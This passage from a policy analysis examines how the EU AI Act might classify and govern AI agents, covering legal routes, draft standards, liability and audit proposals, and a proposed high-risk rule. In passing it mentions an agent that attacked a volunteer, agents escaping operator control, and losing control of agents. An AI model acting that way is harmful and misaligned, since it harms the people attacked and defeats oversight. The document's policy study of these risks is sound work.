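- Known probabilities of harm. An agent changes its surroundings as it works, and so changes what can go wrong.

Faroldi calls these failures conceptual and thinks better data or testing would not resolve them. That claim is too strong for most agents on sale. A provider cannot list every sequence of commands a coding agent might produce, but it can limit the agent's tools and permissions so that no command reaches the customer database. Such limits bound the possible harm without requiring the provider to predict the agent's behaviour.

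Faroldi accepts something similar for agents in restricted settings. One of his proposed measures is to write down a list of constraints, estimate how likely the agent is to violate each, and add up the results. Suppose tests suggest that the recruitment agent sends a CV outside the company in 0.02% of applications and rejects someone without approval in 0.1%. At 400 applications a day, the expected number of violations is:

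400 × (0.0002 + 0.001) = 0.48

That is about one every two days. A leaked CV and an unapproved rejection are not equally serious, so a standard would also have to weight them differently.

Ruling out rare violations takes a lot of testing. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without a violation, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. To show that the agent leaks fewer than 0.02% of CVs, a provider would need about 15,000 tests without a leak. This is feasible with simulated applications, provided they resemble real ones.

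For fully general agents, Faroldi wants governance closer to the way law treats people. Developers would design agents to recognise legal rules as reasons for action, not as costs to weigh against gains. Faroldi says such agents would respond to reasons "by construction if properly designed", but it is doubtful whether anyone can build them that way. It is also hard to see how an authority would check, since Faroldi himself holds that observation cannot reliably separate an agent that accepts a rule from one that merely complies. For both reasons, this part of the brief is best read as a research programme.

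### Four legal routes

The Commission, the standards bodies and the EU's lawmakers can each change something about how the Act treats agents.

| Route | What it can change | Who decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | How the Commission reads "intended purpose" and the exemptions | The Commission | Months |
| Harmonised standards | How providers meet the duties, but not which agents have them | The standards bodies, then the Commission | Years |
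| Delegated act under Article 7 | The uses within the eight areas of Annex III | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Three to six months for objections, after the drafting |
| New legislation | Anything, including a test based on agency | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | About eight months for the Digital Omnibus, over three years for the Act |

Guidelines are the quickest route but the least secure. The Commission could use the final version to explain how it treats agents whose permissions go well beyond their stated purpose. But it could not use guidelines to make coding a high-risk use, and a court could reject its interpretation.

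Article 7 lets the Commission add a use to Annex III. Before doing so, it must consider how autonomously the system acts and whether a person can override a decision that may lead to harm. Other criteria include how many people the system could affect and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Agency therefore already helps determine what is high-risk when the Commission revises Annex III, but not when a provider classifies its own product.

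The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if the system is intended for one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. General coding agents don't meet the first condition. But critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas, so the Commission could probably add agents intended to change the software that runs critical cloud services. That would cover the most worrying use of coding agents now outside the high-risk rules, without a new law. Any other extension, including a general test of agency, would require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

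### Where the standards stand

Many of the reform proposals depend on harmonised standards, which are late. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews each finished standard against the Act before it is cited in the Official Journal. Only the quality management standard has completed this process so far. It took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows it fully still has no agreed way to show that its agent is safe.

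The standards on the agent itself are still drafts. CEN and CENELEC opened the risk management standard to comment in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists 12 January 2027 as the publication date for the cybersecurity standard. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the European committee on AI and 35 in development.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional measure under which a delayed draft standard can skip the formal vote if it passes the comment stage (*Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The committee then addresses the comments in the next version. If reviewers object that a draft neglects agents, the first edition may therefore appear without the correction, and providers could rely on that edition once the Official Journal cites it.

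It is uncertain how well the standards will suit agents. *Ahead of the Curve*, a June 2025 report by Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for The Future Society, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful, reporting that the draft on risk management requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness when they identify its risks. But their list of drafts also dates from January, before the public comments.

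Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to answer three questions first: how people can oversee autonomous agents, how to manage personal data that an agent keeps collecting, and what accuracy means for open-ended tasks. A standard could do much to answer the first, for instance by requiring providers to measure how many planted errors reviewers catch, which Article 14 leaves open.

Gardhouse and colleagues note that most of the people who write the standards come from industry, because few universities and campaign groups can afford to take part. In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the process fails altogether, the Commission can write binding "common specifications" instead.

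### Proposals that keep the present classes

Several proposals, including *Ahead of the Curve*, would leave classification alone and make the existing duties work better. In a talk on the report, Staes-Polet described duties spread along the supply chain according to what each company knows. The model's maker would map broad ways things could go wrong, the agent's provider would turn these into specific scenarios, and the deployer might only have to fill in a form. The maker would carry particular responsibility because it has the most money and expertise. This is practical, but the form should ask about permissions, since the deployer may be the only one who knows them.

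Gardhouse and Oueslati also want the AI Office to tell model makers which agentic uses of their models they should foresee, how to reduce the risk of losing control of an agent, and who is responsible when several agents cause harm that none would have caused alone. The Office could publish such guidance fairly quickly, and the duties it would explain already apply.

In the longer run, Gardhouse and colleagues would shift attention from the model or system as a product to the tools, permissions and interfaces around it. They suggest using contract, tort and financial law, which already govern many of the settings where agents act. They also want authorities to monitor agents' behaviour continuously instead of relying on occasional reports. The European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, likewise called for continuous oversight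 in ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). Neither proposal specifies what an authority would do with a constant stream of logs from thousands of companies. A duty to keep good records and hand them over on request would bring much of the benefit at far less cost.

### Proposals that act on agency directly

Boddy and Joseph would regulate agency itself, using the probes they propose for measuring it. Before releasing a high-risk agent, developers would have to show, through tests comparable to crash tests for cars, that it stays controllable and within its permitted level of agency under adversarial conditions. Each industry would have its own limits. An agent in critical infrastructure, for example, might have to score low on independent operation but could score high on persistence, for reliability. Developers would have to stop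 developing or deploying any system whose agency exceeded a fixed ceiling.

All of this requires a reliable measure of agency, which does not yet exist. A legal ceiling would also attract lawsuits from the first company to exceed it, and a regulator would need to defend the chosen limit. Lawmakers could achieve some of the same aims without a probe. To make a recruitment agent less persistent, for example, they could require its email tool to stop after two unanswered messages to a candidate.

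Their fourth idea, insurance, could more easily work without the probes. Insurers would charge more for agents with high agency in sensitive fields and less if the provider added safeguards, much as car insurers once pushed for airbags. They could base prices on permissions, controls and past claims, but they would need enough claims, and there are still few for most kinds of agent.

Stefano Valente's *The Interposition Problem* (2026), posted on a forum that the Commission hosts, instead proposes a "non-delegable core" of actions that an agent may never take alone, whatever its user has agreed to. The core would include large irrevocable payments, binding contracts, irreversible medical decisions and public statements with serious consequences. Valente would let users set the payment threshold, which weakens the prohibition because a careless user could set it very high. He adds the creation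 of further agents to the list in a reply to a comment. Coding agents routinely start helper agents, so requiring approval for each one would produce the rubber-stamping that he warns about elsewhere.

Valente's more useful suggestion is that providers disclose which kinds of action an agent can take on its own, which need approval and which it cannot take. This list would fill a gap in the Act's disclosure duties at little cost, and an auditor could check it against the agent's settings.

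### Identifiers, liability and outside audits

An agent identifier is a label on an agent's actions that can be traced to the company or person responsible for the agent. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief by the European think tank Interface and the Ada Lovelace Institute, suggests using identifiers and mandatory logs to find out who is at fault. If the OpenClaw agent had carried an identifier, the volunteer it attacked would have known where to complain. Identifiers do little about agents that have escaped their operator's control or whose operator wants to hide, so they would work best if websites and payment services refused unlabelled agents. But that would burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

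Interface's main proposal is a scale of five levels of autonomy for deciding who is liable when an agent causes harm. At levels 1 and 2, the user largely remains liable. Responsibility begins to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and at level 5 they bear most of it. The proposal is modelled on British law on self-driving cars, under which the person in the car is not liable for how it drives itself.

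The comparison is helpful up to a point, but a car has one task and its manufacturer determines how it drives. An employer can turn off an agent's approval step in a minute, and it would be odd if that moved liability to the developer. Courts would need to consider who chose the level as well as the level itself. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, prefer to divide responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm. This is fairer but less predictable than a scale.

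Another option is compulsory outside audits, which Hartmann and colleagues want at least for high-risk systems. To extend audits to agents outside Annex III, lawmakers would first have to decide which are worth auditing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act avoid that problem by regulating large developers instead of products, so nobody has to work out what an agent is for. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a small company can also build a dangerous agent.

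### Costs, timing and incentives

Figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. In the trade news article *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. At that rate, a small firm with three agents might pay between about €72,000 and €121,000. The cost could be higher if replacing an agent's model or adding a tool requires another conformity assessment. This expense is minor for a product used by thousands of companies, but it could make a product with ten customers unviable.

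Extending the duties would also add to authorities' work. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the experts who led the drafting of the Code proposed 200 staff to implement the Act at EU level. The AI Office had about 125 in late 2025 for all its work. Senior technical posts there pay the equivalent of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. If the EU doubled the number of agents classed as high-risk without hiring anyone, most of the new duties would go unenforced.

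Lawmakers have just postponed the high-risk duties and narrowed their scope rather than extending them. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that they should have gone further, because the Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems, and the amendment only bought time. On this view, classifying agents as high-risk would extend rules that are already too burdensome.

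Because of the postponement, no recruitment agent has yet had to meet the high-risk duties, so there is no evidence of how well they work. It would be rash to extend them widely before there is. But if an extension treated existing products as the 2026 amendment does, every agent sold in the meantime could stay exempt until its design changed significantly.

Any rule based on agency would give providers a reason to make their agents look less autonomous. The easiest way would be to add a nominal approval step, but a provider might also split one agent into several, each with modest permissions. Under liability rules like Interface's, a developer would want a low rating and its customers a high one, and that conflict might at least expose some false labels.

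A provider that avoids the duties by removing the agent's power to delete databases is not evading such a rule, because it has done what the rule was meant to achieve. Lawmakers should therefore reward limits that software enforces, and give little credit for a statement in the documentation or a button.

### One possible rule applied to three agents

Suppose lawmakers kept both existing routes into the high-risk class and added a third. An agent would also be high-risk if:

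- it can take an action that could seriously harm people outside the organisation that uses it;
- that action is hard to undo;
- nothing outside the model blocks the action or holds it until a person has approved it.

The table applies this rule to the recruitment agent, to a browser agent whose provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses, and to a coding agent with access to a company's servers.

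| Agent | Status now | Status with the added rule | A way to avoid the added rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent that sends rejections itself | High-risk | High-risk | None that matters, since Annex III still applies |
| Browser agent with consistent exclusions | Not high-risk | High-risk if it can publish or send things unasked | Hold posts and messages for the user's approval |
| Coding agent with server access | Usually not high-risk | High-risk if it can destroy customers' data | Keep backups that the agent cannot reach |

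The recruitment agent shows why agency should be an extra route and not a replacement for intended purpose. If the employer made the mail server hold every rejection for a recruiter, the added rule would no longer apply. The agent would still rank the candidates, and a recruiter in a hurry would still follow the ranking, which is a risk that only Annex III addresses.

The rule would cover only some of the harms the browser agent could cause. An agent that can post an attack on a stranger would be high-risk until its provider required approval before publication. But if a letting agency ignored the exclusions and used the agent to rank tenants, the rule would not apply, however unfair the ranking, because reading pages and writing a list are not irreversible actions. Approval is also a weak safeguard against harmful posts, because the user who asked for the post is the one who approves it.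 A short delay before publication, during which the user could withdraw the post, might do more good.

Coding agents are the hardest case because the customer decides what they can access. A provider may sell an agent for use in an isolated test environment, and a customer may then give it the password to live servers. If providers had to classify the agent by the widest access any customer could grant, nearly every coding agent would be high-risk, including those students use for homework. Placing the duties on whoever grants the access could make a two-person web shop responsible for a conformity assessment.

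Lighter duties would make the second option workable. The provider would supply the agent with deletion switched off, state what the agent can do in each configuration, and keep a log that the agent cannot alter. A customer that switched deletion on would have to keep separate backups and report serious incidents, but would not need to write technical documentation for software it did not build. The full high-risk duties could then apply only to agents that operate critical cloud services. The Commission could probably add these agents to Annex III under its existing powers.
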